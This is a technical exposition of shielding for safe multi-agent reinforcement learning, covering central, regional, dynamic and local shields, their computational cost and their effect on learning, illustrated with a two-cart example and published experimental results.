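Some algorithms still need a small change. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to $s'$, it moves this estimate towards

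$$r+\gamma\max_{b\in\lambda(s')}Q(s',b).$$

In the version that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the maximum covers only the safe actions in $s'$. Suppose a single policy chooses for both carts, every step gives a reward of $-1$, and all estimates start at 0. The carts never carry out the forbidden action $(1,1)$ in the state $(2,1,1)$, so its estimate stays at 0 while the estimates for the safe actions fall below 0. A maximum over all actions would therefore stay at 0 and make the state look better than it is.

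With replacement, there are two actions and only one outcome. The agent can record the executed action with the reward it really earned. What to record for the rejected action is less obvious, since the environment never carried it out. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options:

- **Record a penalty.** The agent learns from an artificial record that the rejected action is bad, without ever experiencing the harm. Even so, nothing guarantees that its final policy is free of unsafe actions.
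- **Record the reward of the replacement.** The agent then has no reason to avoid the unsafe action and may go on choosing it. This does no harm while the shield is there to replace it.

The shield has to stay in place after training under either option. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. The agent can then learn about every rejected action from a single step. In their 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, the agent found the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalties for rejected ones. Otherwise, it settled on a worse path.

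### Raising the collision penalty instead

Penalties cannot prevent collisions early in training, but a large enough penalty might eliminate them by the end. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested this on four grid maps (ISR, Pentagon, MIT and SUNY). On each map, two agents must get from their starting cells to their targets without colliding. At each step, an agent can stay or move up, down, left or right.

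They tested two learning algorithms without a shield, gradually increasing the penalty for a collision. In independent Q-learning, each agent learns without taking the other into account. In CQ-learning, the agents act independently most of the time and take each other into account only where they have detected a conflict. Every pair of agents trained for 1,000 episodes and then ran 10 evaluation episodes. The results are averages over 10 independent runs.

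For independent Q-learning, raising the collision penalty did not reliably eliminate collisions, and the agents needed more steps to reach their targets. On the MIT and SUNY maps, some agents stopped trying to reach their targets to avoid the penalty. Staying away can earn more on average: if reaching the target earns 100 points and the trip carries a 10% risk of a collision, the expected penalty outweighs the reward once a collision loses the agent more than 1,000 points.

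CQ-learning did better. Its collisions fell quickly at a fairly low cost, but they did not disappear on every map.

### Results with a central shield

In the main comparison, each agent lost 30 points for colliding with another agent, 10 for hitting a wall and 1 for an ordinary move, and gained 100 for reaching the target. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues trained CQ-learning with and without a central shield, again for 1,000 episodes in each of 10 runs. The table gives averages from the evaluation episodes after training, in which the agents still acted at random 5 per cent of the time.

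| Map | Fewest possible steps | Steps, no shield | Steps, shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield | Collisions, no shield | Collisions, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.66 | 7.03 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 10.96 | 12.08 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 0.20 | 0 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.93 | 28.38 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 0.90 | 0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 13.97 | 11.97 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 0.30 | 0 |

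The collision figures are probably totals for the ten evaluation episodes of a run, although the caption calls them averages. For independent Q-learning on the SUNY map, the paper lists 72.60 collisions and an average reward of about −160. If there were 72.60 collisions per episode, they alone would have lowered the reward by more than 2,000 points. If the figures are totals, the 0.90 on the MIT map means nine collisions in 100 episodes.

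With the shield, the agents earned more reward and arrived sooner on three of the four maps. On the Pentagon map, they earned about half a point less and took one extra step. The table has no measure of spread, so a gap this small may be due to chance.

The largest gain, on the MIT map, probably has as much to do with CQ-learning as with the shield. Independent Q-learning without a shield did better there than shielded CQ-learning, with 20.84 steps, a reward of 77.33 and no collisions in evaluation. The absence of collisions in evaluation proves little about safety by itself, since nothing prevented these unshielded agents from colliding.

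All of these figures describe the agents after training. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues claim that the shield guarantees no collisions during training in all four maps, which follows from their proof if the model is sound. Their learning curves for the 1,000 training episodes show rewards, and the agents with the central shield had the highest reward most of the time. They report collision counts during training only for a separate experiment, with shields divided by location.

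### Does a shield harm learning?

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues conclude that shields guarantee safety "without compromising the learning performance". They prove the safety guarantee, but their evidence that agents still converge on good policies at a similar speed comes only from experiments. They leave a theoretical analysis of convergence out of scope.

Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a single agent can still converge with a shield. The environment and the shield together form a new Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on all Markov decision processes also converges with a shield. If the specification depends on past events, the agent must be able to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. The shield must also choose replacement actions by a fixed rule, or at random with fixed probabilities, because otherwise the agent would face a changing environment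 during training.

Part of this argument carries over to several agents. Let $\sigma(s,a)$ be the joint action that the shield lets through when the agents choose $a$ in state $s$. From the agents' point of view, the transition probabilities are then

$$\tilde P(s,a,s')=P(s,\sigma(s,a),s').$$

If $\sigma$ is fixed, this is again a Markov game. But most multi-agent algorithms have no general convergence guarantee for the shield to preserve. As ElSayed-Aly and colleagues explain, each agent's environment changes while the others learn, which breaks an assumption behind the single-agent convergence proofs.

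A shield can make one agent's results depend on the others in a new way. Suppose again that the shield stops cart 1 whenever both carts in $(2,1,1)$ choose to hold speed 1. Early in training, when cart 2 still picks its new speed at random, cart 1 gets stopped and penalized one time in three when it tries to hold its speed. This happens every time once cart 2 has learned to always hold its speed, and never if cart 2 learns to brake instead. The same action in the same state can therefore lead to good or bad results for cart 1, depending on what cart 2 has learned so far.

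The penalties can also change the agents' incentives. In a team whose members all receive the same reward, penalizing only the corrected agent makes their rewards differ, so a convergence proof that assumes a common reward would no longer apply.

### Masking and replacement in later experiments

Replacement can also distort exploration. Suppose both carts in $(2,1,1)$ pick their new speeds at random, and the shield breaks ties first by keeping the carts as fast as possible, then by slowing cart 1. The carts then execute $(0,1)$ in five of nine cases on average, $(1,0)$ in three and $(0,0)$ in one. Masking a policy that picks among the nine pairs at random would give each safe pair a probability of one third.

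Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods directly, but only for single agents. They used two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. They tested masking, replacement by a random safe action, and projection, which picks the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. The central shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues is a projection if distance is measured by the number of agents whose action changes.

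All three methods prevented every violation. On the quadrotor task, replacement earned the most reward on average. But the masking results are hard to apply to the carts, because most of the tasks tested had continuous actions. The masking method for continuous actions was new and allowed only box-shaped sets of safe actions. For discrete actions, Krasowski and colleagues found masking effective and easy to implement.

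Performance also depended on which actions the agents recorded for learning. Agents did best when they recorded the action they had chosen, with a penalty if the shield had changed it. When the shield replaced actions, performance fell if agents also recorded the executed action, a combination that Alshiekh and colleagues propose in their penalty option. The drop was especially clear with PPO, which assumes that its data come from its current policy. Replacement actions often violate this assumption because the agent might rarely have chosen them itself. Q-learning can use such data, so the combination suits it better.

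Penalizing corrected actions helped with the quadrotor but hurt in the 15-by-9 grid. Whether doing so helps seems to depend on the task and the algorithm, and Krasowski and colleagues themselves warn that penalties may need careful tuning or fail in other environments.

How much a shield affects learning also depends on how often it intervenes. When Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent playing the submarine game *Seaquest*, it learned as well as it did without the shield, but no longer broke the two safety rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), which studies agents that see only part of their environment, found only a marginal improvement in a task where the shield rarely restricted the agent. In other tasks, the shield sped up learning.

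The evidence for several agents is more limited. Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithm variants on six cooperative tasks, including warehouse robots and a platoon of cars. They used a single shielded policy for all agents as the benchmark for reward. Shields that gave each agent a separate list of permitted actions earned less reward, where such lists were possible at all, because the permissions had to be divided among the agents. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also attributes poorer policies to how a shield divides its work, in this case by location.

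Allowing more actions does not always help agents learn, however. Adalat and colleagues note that many of the allowed actions may earn little reward, while a stricter shield can make it easier for agents to find a way to coordinate well. For instance, if the shield always gives cart 2 the right of way, the carts no longer have to learn which of them should yield.

### Removing the shield after training

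*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a shield could be used only during training, until the agents had learned to be safe by themselves. The test used a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which one snake learned and the other was part of its environment. The probabilistic shield looked a limited number of steps ahead and blocked actions whose risk was too high compared with the safest option.

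The shielded agents performed better during learning in every setting, but in most experiments the policies they learned were less safe than those learned without a shield. An agent that never experiences a crash learns little about avoiding one. Könighofer and colleagues tried to correct this with negative rewards for blocked actions, but most of the resulting policies were still less safe.

The shield therefore has to stay in place for as long as the agents are in use. With a central shield, every agent must stay connected to it, and the shield's table must cover every situation the group can get into.

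## How the cost grows with the number of agents, and dividing the check by location

A central shield takes computing time to build, because a program must solve the safety game, and to run, because the shield must check a joint action at every step. The workflow in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, solves the game once, offline, before training begins.

Checking takes little computing time. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) trained pairs of agents for 2.5 million steps on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used. Each run took about five minutes on one processor core, or roughly 0.12 milliseconds per step, including the simulated map, the learning and the shield.

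Correcting an unsafe joint action can also take little computation, even with many agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions, but only 40 of these change one agent's chosen action, and 720 change two. A shield that tries the smallest changes first will often find a safe joint action among these.

The one-off computation is the real obstacle.

### Each added agent multiplies the game

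Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the size of its graph, as *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) notes. But Geeraerts and colleagues point out that in typical applications, the size of that graph is at least exponential in the size of the description from which a program builds it.

Suppose each agent can be in any of 100 positions and has five moves:

| Agents | Joint positions | Joint actions | Combinations to check |
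|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 1 million | 125 | 125 million |
| 4 | 100 million | 625 | 62.5 billion |
| 10 | $10^{20}$ | about 9.8 million | about $10^{27}$ |

Every added agent multiplies the work by 500. A program that checks a billion combinations per second takes about a minute for one round of deletions with four agents, about nine hours with five, and about half a year with six.

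The safety specification can also make the number of states grow exponentially. According to *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016), the worst-case time is exponential in the size of the specification. Suppose a rule about one valve needs an automaton with four states to track when the valve last moved. Ten valves under the same rule need $4^{10}$ combined automaton states, about a million, not counting the water levels.

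### Measured costs

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues computed each shield in their experiments within two minutes on an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory. But on the grid maps, they could not compute a central shield for more than two agents.

This failure is probably due to their software as well as the size of the problem. The largest map is 10 by 23 cells, so three agents have at most about 12 million joint positions and 1.5 billion combinations to check. A program written for this one task could check that many. A better program would handle only one or two more agents, though, and ten agents would still be too many.

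Using the same synthesis tool, Slugs, Melcer and colleagues needed about five minutes on a laptop to compute a shield for two agents. The shield had 71,130 states before they removed duplicate and unreachable ones. In a second environment, the agents had momentum, so each action changed an agent's movement instead of setting it. The shield for two agents there had 170,348 states. Splitting a central shield into one shield per agent took less than 30 seconds, but this requires computing the central shield first.

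The slowest case comes from Brorholt and colleagues' study of a column of cars, in which each car must stay less than 200 metres behind the one in front without hitting it. The environment controls the front car and agents control the others. With three cars, and therefore two agents, they stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. At that rate, the full computation would have taken more than two weeks.

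Lowering the maximum distance from 200 metres to 50 left about a sixteenth of the combinations of distances, because three cars have two gaps between them. The computation then finished in 78 minutes. Separate shields based on promises between the cars took 3 seconds for the same task.

### What abstraction saves

Abstraction reduced the two carts' 44,550 states to 891 by keeping only the gap and the speeds. With more carts on the same 100-cell track, a state must list the gap between each pair of neighbours and the speed of every cart:

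| Carts | States with exact positions | States with gaps only | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44,550 | 891 | 50-fold |
| 3 | 4,365,900 | 130,977 | 33-fold |
| 4 | 317,619,225 | 12,704,769 | 25-fold |

The abstraction removes one variable from the state, the position of the whole group on the track. The number of states is still the product of the numbers of values the remaining variables can take. The simplified model of three carts is larger than the exact model of two, so in this example adding one agent enlarges the model by more than the abstraction shrinks it.

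One shield can also serve many environments. Melcer and colleagues built their abstraction from the relative positions of the two agents, leaving out walls and rewards. A single central shield then covered all four maps, with fixed and random starting positions, and they expect it to prevent collisions on any grid with similar dynamics.

### What symbolic representation saves

A program can also describe a set of states with a formula instead of listing the states one by one. The winning region of the two carts is the set of states with $g \ge 1 + (\text{number of carts at speed 2})$, and this formula is just as short for a track of a million cells as for one of 100. *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015), a report on a contest between synthesis programs, says that manipulating formulas instead of enumerating states is important for scalability.

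Most programs in that contest stored these formulas as binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram encodes each state as a string of bits and represents a set of states as a branching series of tests on those bits. Where two branches continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation only once, so a set of billions of states can fit into a small diagram if it has a regular structure.

Each round keeps a state if *there is* a joint action for which *all* possible successors lie in the current set. Decision diagrams suit safety games in particular because programs can evaluate both "there is" and "all" directly on the diagrams. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* gives this as one reason the diagrams remained dominant in synthesis after other methods had largely replaced them in checking finished designs.

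The saving depends on how regular the set of states is and on the order in which the diagram tests the bits. For example, suppose there are four agents and 128 cells, seven bits encode each position, and the diagram represents the set of states in which no two agents share a cell. If the diagram tests all the bits of one agent before moving on to the next, it needs a separate branch for every set of three cells that the first three agents can occupy, which makes 341,376 branches. If it tests the first bit of every agent, then the second bit of every agent, and so on, it only has to track which agents have had identical bits so far, which gives 15 possible groupings for four agents.

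A good order is not always available. The diagrams are known to explode in size for certain structures, and the contest report also names their growth as a problem. Symbolic methods can therefore make an otherwise impossible computation easy, but there is no guarantee that they will when an agent is added.

### One shield per region

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues avoid the large game by using *factored shields*, each of which covers one region of space and checks only the agents currently in it. Agents in distant parts of a map cannot collide in the next step, so their actions don't need to be checked together.

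The difficult part is the border between regions. At each time step the method works as follows:

1. **Assign the agents.** The program finds the region that each agent is in. If an agent's action could take it across a border, the program assigns the agent to both regions. The action then counts as a request to leave the old region and a request to join the new one.
2. **Check each region.** Each shield checks the joint action of the agents assigned to it and replaces unsafe actions with a default safe action, such as staying put.
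3. **Compare the answers.** An agent crosses the border only if both shields accept its requests. Otherwise it takes the default action.

As with their central shield, an agent whose action the method changes receives a penalty.

In the paper's example, two robots move along a corridor of six cells, with one shield for cells 1 to 3 and another for cells 4 to 6. The blue robot stays in cell 3 while the orange robot tries to move there from cell 4. The shield for cells 4 to 6 lets the orange robot leave, but the shield for cells 1 to 3 blocks it from entering because the robots would collide. The orange robot therefore stays in cell 4.

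This could endanger a third robot about to move from cell 5 into cell 4. To prevent that, each shield allows in advance for the possibility that the neighbouring shield may block any exit. In the safety game, the environment's player decides whether an agent that asks to leave does so. The right-hand shield must therefore keep the third robot out of cell 4 until the orange robot has gone.

The same assumption stops two robots from swapping places across the border. Suppose blue wants to move from cell 3 to cell 4 and orange from 4 to 3. The left-hand shield blocks orange's entry because orange would run into blue if blue's exit failed. The right-hand shield blocks blue's entry for the same reason. The two shields prevent the collision even though neither covers both cells.

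The default action has to be safe wherever a neighbouring shield might block an agent from entering. For robots that can stop instantly, staying put is a safe default. A cart at speed 2 can't stay put, because it must roll forward at least one more cell. Regional shields on the track would therefore have to treat every border as possibly closed and let a cart enter the last cell before a border at speed 1 at most. The carts would then slow down at every border, even on an empty track.

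### Why regions are cheaper

Let the map have $r$ regions with $c$ cells each, let each agent have $|A|$ actions, and let each region admit at most $m$ agents. For $n$ agents without momentum, the number of combinations to check is roughly

$$(rc)^n\,|A|^n \ \text{ for a central shield and } \ r\,(c+1)^m\,(|A|+2)^m \ \text{ for regional shields.}$$

The extra position stands for "outside the region", and the two extra actions are the requests to join and leave. The computation needed for regional shields no longer depends on the total number of agents and is exponential only in the cap $m$.

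For a 3-by-3 block and five actions, a shield for two agents has 4,900 combinations to check, a shield for three has 343,000, and a shield for four has 24 million. The games are also separate, so several computers can solve them at the same time. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) similarly splits a single agent's model into parts and computes their shields in parallel.

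### Results with regional shields

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tested regional shields on the four grid maps, where they could also run a central shield for comparison. They used 3-by-3 blocks and two agents trained with CQ-learning. Neither kind of shield allowed a collision. The table gives averages from the evaluation after training.

| Map | Steps, central | Steps, regional | Reward, central | Reward, regional |
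|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 7.03 | 7.31 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 12.08 | 13.20 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 28.38 | 29.96 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 11.97 | 14.02 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

The paper describes the policies as similar in quality, which is fair for three of the maps. On the MIT map, the regional shields halved the reward. Waiting at borders cannot explain this, because the agents took only 1.6 more steps on average and the penalty for an ordinary step is one point. Bumping into walls, with a penalty of 10 points each time, might explain it, but the paper gives no reason.

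The second test had four agents, which was too many for the central shield. Each agent was a particle that had to reach its own target in two tasks, "cross" and "antipodal". Agents earned more reward the closer they were to their targets and lost one point per collision. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues limited positions to steps of 0.1 and gave each shield a region of 5 by 5 steps. The agents learned with MADDPG, an algorithm in which each agent trains neural networks to imitate the other agents' policies.

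Over 20,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs, the unshielded agents had about 207 collisions in the cross task and 14,419 in the antipodal task. The shielded agents had none in either. These collisions were counted during training, when the guarantee matters most, whereas the figures for the grid maps come from evaluation.

In the cross task, shielded and unshielded agents earned similar rewards. In the antipodal task, the unshielded agents earned more, but they collided about 70 times as often as in the cross task. If each collision fell in a different episode, roughly seven episodes in ten had one. A collision loses only one point, so an agent can earn more by taking the direct route and hitting another agent. The shielded agents' lower reward is therefore partly the result of following a rule that the reward function hardly reflected. Delays at borders may also have reduced it.

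### Where regions stop helping

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues drew the regions by hand, using what they knew about each problem, and left automatic methods to future work. Large regions bring back the computational burden of a central shield, while small ones create more borders where agents have to wait.

The cap on agents per region can block movement when regions are full. A shield computed for three agents cannot check four, so it must block a fourth from entering. Suppose two neighbouring regions are full and one agent in each tries to move to the other. Either agent might fail to leave its region, so neither region's shield can allow the other agent to enter. Both agents must wait until an agent leaves one of the two regions for a third.

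Raising the cap helps only as long as the program can still solve the game. If all the agents may meet in one region, the cap has to equal the total number of agents, and the exponential growth returns. Brorholt and colleagues object that factored shields bring a significant gain only if very few agents ever interact.

The safety rule must also be one that can be checked region by region. A rule against collisions fits, because a map is free of collisions if every region is and no collision happens at a border. A rule that at most three robots may charge their batteries at once does not fit, because it concerns robots in all regions together. The chemical plant that Brorholt and colleagues use as a test does not fit either. Pipes link its ten production units, and each unit's tank level depends on the units it supplies and draws from, so two units far apart can interact directly if a pipe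 joins them.

### Shields that merge and split

Fixed borders cause unnecessary waiting. Two robots that want to cross a border in the same direction could do so safely, but the second has to wait because its shield must allow for the possibility that the first is turned back. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, therefore replaces the fixed regions with *dynamic shields* that follow the agents.

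At each step, a program groups agents by their current states, for instance by how close together they are. Each group has one shield that checks its members' joint action. When two groups meet, the program computes a merged shield for all their members, and when agents move apart, it splits the shield. Adalat and colleagues say this suits interactions between nearby agents.

The groups keep changing, so the program cannot compute all the shields before training. Instead, it computes them while the agents run. To keep this fast, each shield covers only the next $k$ steps from the group's current state. The program adds a step counter to the safety game and ends the game after $k$ steps. It computes a new shield when the old one expires, when the group changes, or when an agent tries to leave the states that the shield covers.

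A short lookahead makes the game much smaller. On an open grid, an agent that moves one cell per step can reach at most 25 cells within three steps. Two agents therefore have at most 625 joint positions, instead of the 10,000 possible across a 100-cell grid. Four agents in one group have at most 390,625, instead of 100 million.

But the program has to repeat this computation again and again. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), which also computes shields during operation, prepares the shield for an agent's next decision while the agent carries out its current task. Agents that must choose an action at every step leave less time for this. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes central shielding when all agents gather in one place, and that they have not analysed its running time.

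Their experiments still show an advantage for dynamic shields over fixed regions. On grid maps with four agents, both kinds of shield prevented all collisions, but agents with dynamic shields collected more reward and took fewer steps. They also tested particles with momentum and a brake in an environment without boundaries, where fixed regions could not cover all the space in advance. Dynamic shields prevented all collisions with 4, 8 and 12 agents. In one of the two tasks, agents trained using MADDPG with a penalty for unsafe behaviour but no shield averaged 1.3, 10.0 and 38.2 collisions, respectively.

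Control barrier functions, a safety method that limits how quickly a system may approach an unsafe state, also prevented every collision in these tests. The dynamic shields earned somewhat more reward with 8 and 12 agents in that task, but the difference was within the reported spread.

### Does a lookahead of k steps keep agents safe forever?

Xiao and colleagues state in a proposition that dynamic shields keep every state and action safe at every time step. They repeat the proposition without proof in a two-page version, *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding* (2023). Brorholt and colleagues object that the shields look only $k$ steps ahead and so do not guarantee safety at all times.

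The proof in the longer paper uses the facts that some shield always covers each agent and that the program renews the shield within $k$ steps. It then applies the correctness argument for central shields, which holds for as long as one shield lasts. The next shield works only if the state in which the program computes it is winning in the new $k$-step game, which the proof does not show.

The two carts show how this can fail. Suppose a shield with a two-step lookahead starts in state $(5,1,1)$. In the first step both carts hold their speed and reach $(3,1,1)$. In the second step cart 1 accelerates and cart 2 stops, which takes them to the doomed state $(1,2,0)$. Neither step causes a collision, so the shield permits both. The shield then expires, and no new one can prevent the crash.

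A larger $k$ does not fix this if each shield runs until it expires, because in its last step a shield only has to prevent an immediate violation, however long its initial lookahead was.

The deletion algorithm gives the exact condition. After $j$ rounds, it has left the set $W_j$ of states from which the agents can avoid violations for at least $j$ more steps. Suppose it reaches the true winning region after $K$ rounds, so that $W_K=W$. If the program renews a $k$-step shield after $m$ steps, the old shield guarantees only that the current state lies in $W_{k-m}$. The new shield needs a state in $W_k$. The old shield is certain to provide one if

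$$k-m\ \ge\ K,$$

because $W_{k-m}$ is then the true winning region. So the guarantee can last forever if the system starts in $W$, the groups do not change and the program renews each shield while at least $K$ steps remain.

For carts with reliable brakes, $K=1$, so a two-step lookahead is enough if the program repeats it at every step. On the wet rail, $K$ grows with the length of the track. A crash from $(99,2,0)$ takes 50 brake failures in a row, so a shorter lookahead will wrongly count this state as safe. For robots that can stop instantly, $K=0$, since standing still avoids collisions from any safe state. The condition then always holds, which is consistent with the lack of collisions on the grid maps. The particles with a brake need a lookahead that covers their stopping time.

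Brorholt and colleagues are therefore right that the proposition does not hold in general. It holds when every safe state is also a winning state. Otherwise, it needs a condition on $k$ that the paper does not state.

Work on single agents has run into the same problem. *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (2024) states that its one-step shield guarantees nothing in the long term. Its two-step shield gives a probabilistic guarantee for every step that begins in a safe state, but does not establish that the next step will also begin in one. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a robot that cannot avoid falling into a vat of acid without a longer lookahead. But looking further ahead takes a lot of computation. The same paper reports that an earlier method, which runs a simulator of Atari games, has a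 substantial overhead with a lookahead of only five steps.

One remedy is to require every lookahead to end in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* (2022) notes that its shield guarantees safety only for a finite time, but that the guarantee could become permanent if every plan ended with the system stopped in a safe state. For example, two carts at rest with a gap between them can stay there without ever colliding.

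Merging groups creates another problem for the proof. While two carts belong to different groups, each has its own shield that does not account for the other cart, so both may travel at full speed. If the program merges the groups only once the gap has shrunk to 5, the carts can go from $(6,2,2)$ to $(2,2,2)$ before a single shield covers both, and the merged shield starts in a doomed state. Merging at a gap of 6 is early enough, because carts in separate groups are then at least 7 cells apart and can get no closer than $(3,2,2)$ in one step, from which both can still stop. The grouping rule must therefore account for the agents' speeds and stopping distances, and the program needs the agents' positions before they are close enough to endanger each other.

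## Local shields that need no communication

A central shield cannot protect robots that lose their radio link. Melcer and colleagues therefore split a central shield into local shields, one per agent. Each local shield restricts its own agent without using information about what the others choose in the same step. A program computes all the local shields together before training, and the agents need no further coordination.

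### Why a central shield cannot simply be cut up

In the state $(2,1,1)$, only the pairs of new speeds $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are safe, so the carts' separate lists of allowed speeds cannot both include speed 1.

Local shields need *independent permissions*, meaning one set of allowed actions per agent such that every combination of actions from these sets is safe. For the carts, the largest such permissions are $\{0,1\}\times\{0\}$ and $\{0\}\times\{0,1\}$. Either choice forbids one cart from using speed 1, which rules out one of the three safe pairs.

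How much they lose depends on the gap. If both carts have speed 1, so that each can choose any new speed from 0 to 2, the numbers are:

| Gap | Safe pairs of new speeds | Most pairs that independent permissions can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 or 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 7 or more | 9 | 9 |

Under other safety rules, local shields have to block far more safe joint actions. Melcer and colleagues mention a rule that an even number of agents must pick a certain action. If ten agents each decide whether to pick it, 512 of the 1,024 joint actions are safe. But any agent with a free choice could make the number odd, so the shields must fix every agent's action, which leaves only one of the 512 safe joint actions.

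A shield with memory raises a second problem, because every agent has to keep its own copy of that memory up to date. In an example from Melcer and colleagues, several agents each control a valve. Every agent can see the flow through all the valves but not whether another agent's valve is open, and an open valve sometimes has no flow by chance. If the shield's memory has to include which valves are open, an agent that sees no flow through another agent's valve cannot tell whether to record it as open or closed.

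Melcer and colleagues address each of these problems with a requirement on the shield. A shield is *Cartesian* if, in every situation, each agent can safely take any action from its own permitted set, whatever the others choose from theirs. It is *unambiguous* if each agent can work out the shield's next state without knowing which actions the others took. To do this, the agents use a *label*, a summary of the safety-relevant facts that all of them can observe, such as their relative positions.

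### Adding actions one at a time

The algorithm does the following for each state of the central shield and each label that can occur there:

1. Pick any joint action that the central shield permits. Each agent's set now contains one action.
2. Take another action of one agent, and list all the joint actions that would become possible if the agent were allowed to use it.
3. Add the action only if the central shield permits every joint action on that list and the agents could still identify the shield's next state from the next label.
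4. Continue until the program has tried every action of every agent.

For the carts in $(2,1,1)$, suppose the program starts with $(0,0)$ and tries cart 1's speeds first:

| Candidate | New pairs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Speed 1 for cart 1 | (1,0) | added |
| Speed 2 for cart 1 | (2,0) | rejected, unsafe |
| Speed 1 for cart 2 | (0,1), (1,1) | rejected, since (1,1) is unsafe |
| Speed 2 for cart 2 | (0,2), (1,2) | rejected, both unsafe |

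Cart 1 may now stop or hold its speed, and cart 2 has to stop. If the program tries cart 2's speeds first, cart 2 gets the choice and cart 1 has to stop. From the starting pair $(1,0)$, cart 1 gets the choice in either order, because allowing cart 2 to use speed 1 would always make $(1,1)$ possible.

Melcer and colleagues call this advantage *right of way*. An agent with right of way must still leave every other agent a safe action, so cart 1, for example, is not allowed to choose speed 2. Within that limit, the agent without right of way has to accommodate whatever the agent with it does.

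A central shield could let cart 2 go first whenever cart 1 stops. Local shields assign the right of way in advance, so cart 2 has to stop even then. Melcer and colleagues suggest varying the order of the agents at random while the algorithm runs. Different agents can then have the right of way in different states, but in any given state it always goes to the same agent. Adalat and colleagues recover some of the lost coordination through promises between agents.

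The order can also affect how many joint actions remain. In $(4,1,1)$, a program that starts with $(0,0)$ and tries cart 1 first gives cart 1 all three speeds and leaves cart 2 only speed 0, which makes three pairs. A program that starts with $(1,1)$ ends with speeds 0 and 1 for both carts, which makes four. Neither result can be extended, so the algorithm can end with the smaller one. Melcer and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm makes arbitrary choices that do not affect safety but may affect performance.

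The carts see the gap and both speeds, so they always know the shield's state. The second half of step 3 matters if they instead see only the gap and have to remember the speeds. In $(5,1,1)$, the program then starts with $(1,1)$ and gives cart 1 all three speeds. The next gap is 4 if cart 1 stopped, 3 if it held its speed, and 2 if it accelerated, so the carts can infer the new speeds. If cart 2 could also stop, a gap of 4 might mean $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$, so the program rejects this addition even though it is safe. Cart 2 therefore has to hold speed 1, and the carts keep three pairs instead of the six they would have if they saw the speeds.

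In this example the check is stricter than necessary. Each cart could find the other's speed by subtracting its own from the change in the gap, but the algorithm uses only the shared label.

### What the safety theorem covers

Melcer and colleagues prove that the resulting local shields enforce whatever the central shield enforces. They show that the local shields never allow a joint action that the central shield would block, because the program checks every combination before it adds an action. They also show that no agent ever runs out of actions, because the joint action from step 1 stays available.

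The theorem assumes that the environment accepts every joint action in every state. The carts satisfy this if a command to brake at speed 0, or to accelerate at speed 2, has no effect. Without the assumption, local shields may not exist. Melcer and colleagues construct an environment with two states that have the same label, where one accepts only $(a,b)$ and the other only $(b,a)$. The agents cannot tell the two states apart, and no joint action works in both.

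The guarantee also requires every agent to follow its own shield. Cart 1 is safe at speed 1 only because cart 2's shield makes cart 2 stop. Every agent's copy of the shield therefore has to work, whereas a central design relies on a single device.

If the central shield is Cartesian and unambiguous, the local shields permit exactly the same joint actions as the central one, so they are as permissive as possible. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees only that at least one joint action remains in each state. Local shields that permit a single safe joint action in each state would meet this guarantee, but the agents would have nothing left to learn.

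### How much freedom the agents keep

In practice, the algorithm keeps many more joint actions than the minimum. On the grid maps, two agents with five actions each have a total of 25 joint actions. The central shield permits 23.30 of these on average, and the local shields permit 22.07. In the environment with momentum, the figures are 21.67 and 20.81. The conversion is quick, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the central shield.

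The loss behind these averages looks larger when measured by blocked joint actions. On the grid maps, the local shields block 2.93 joint actions on average instead of 1.70. The loss can also be concentrated at small gaps. With both carts at speed 1, the best independent permissions keep 8.69 of 8.76 safe pairs on average over all 99 gaps on the track, but they lose one in three safe pairs at gap 2. Melcer and colleagues likewise found that their local shields were stricter when the agents were close together, where at most one of them may enter a contested area.

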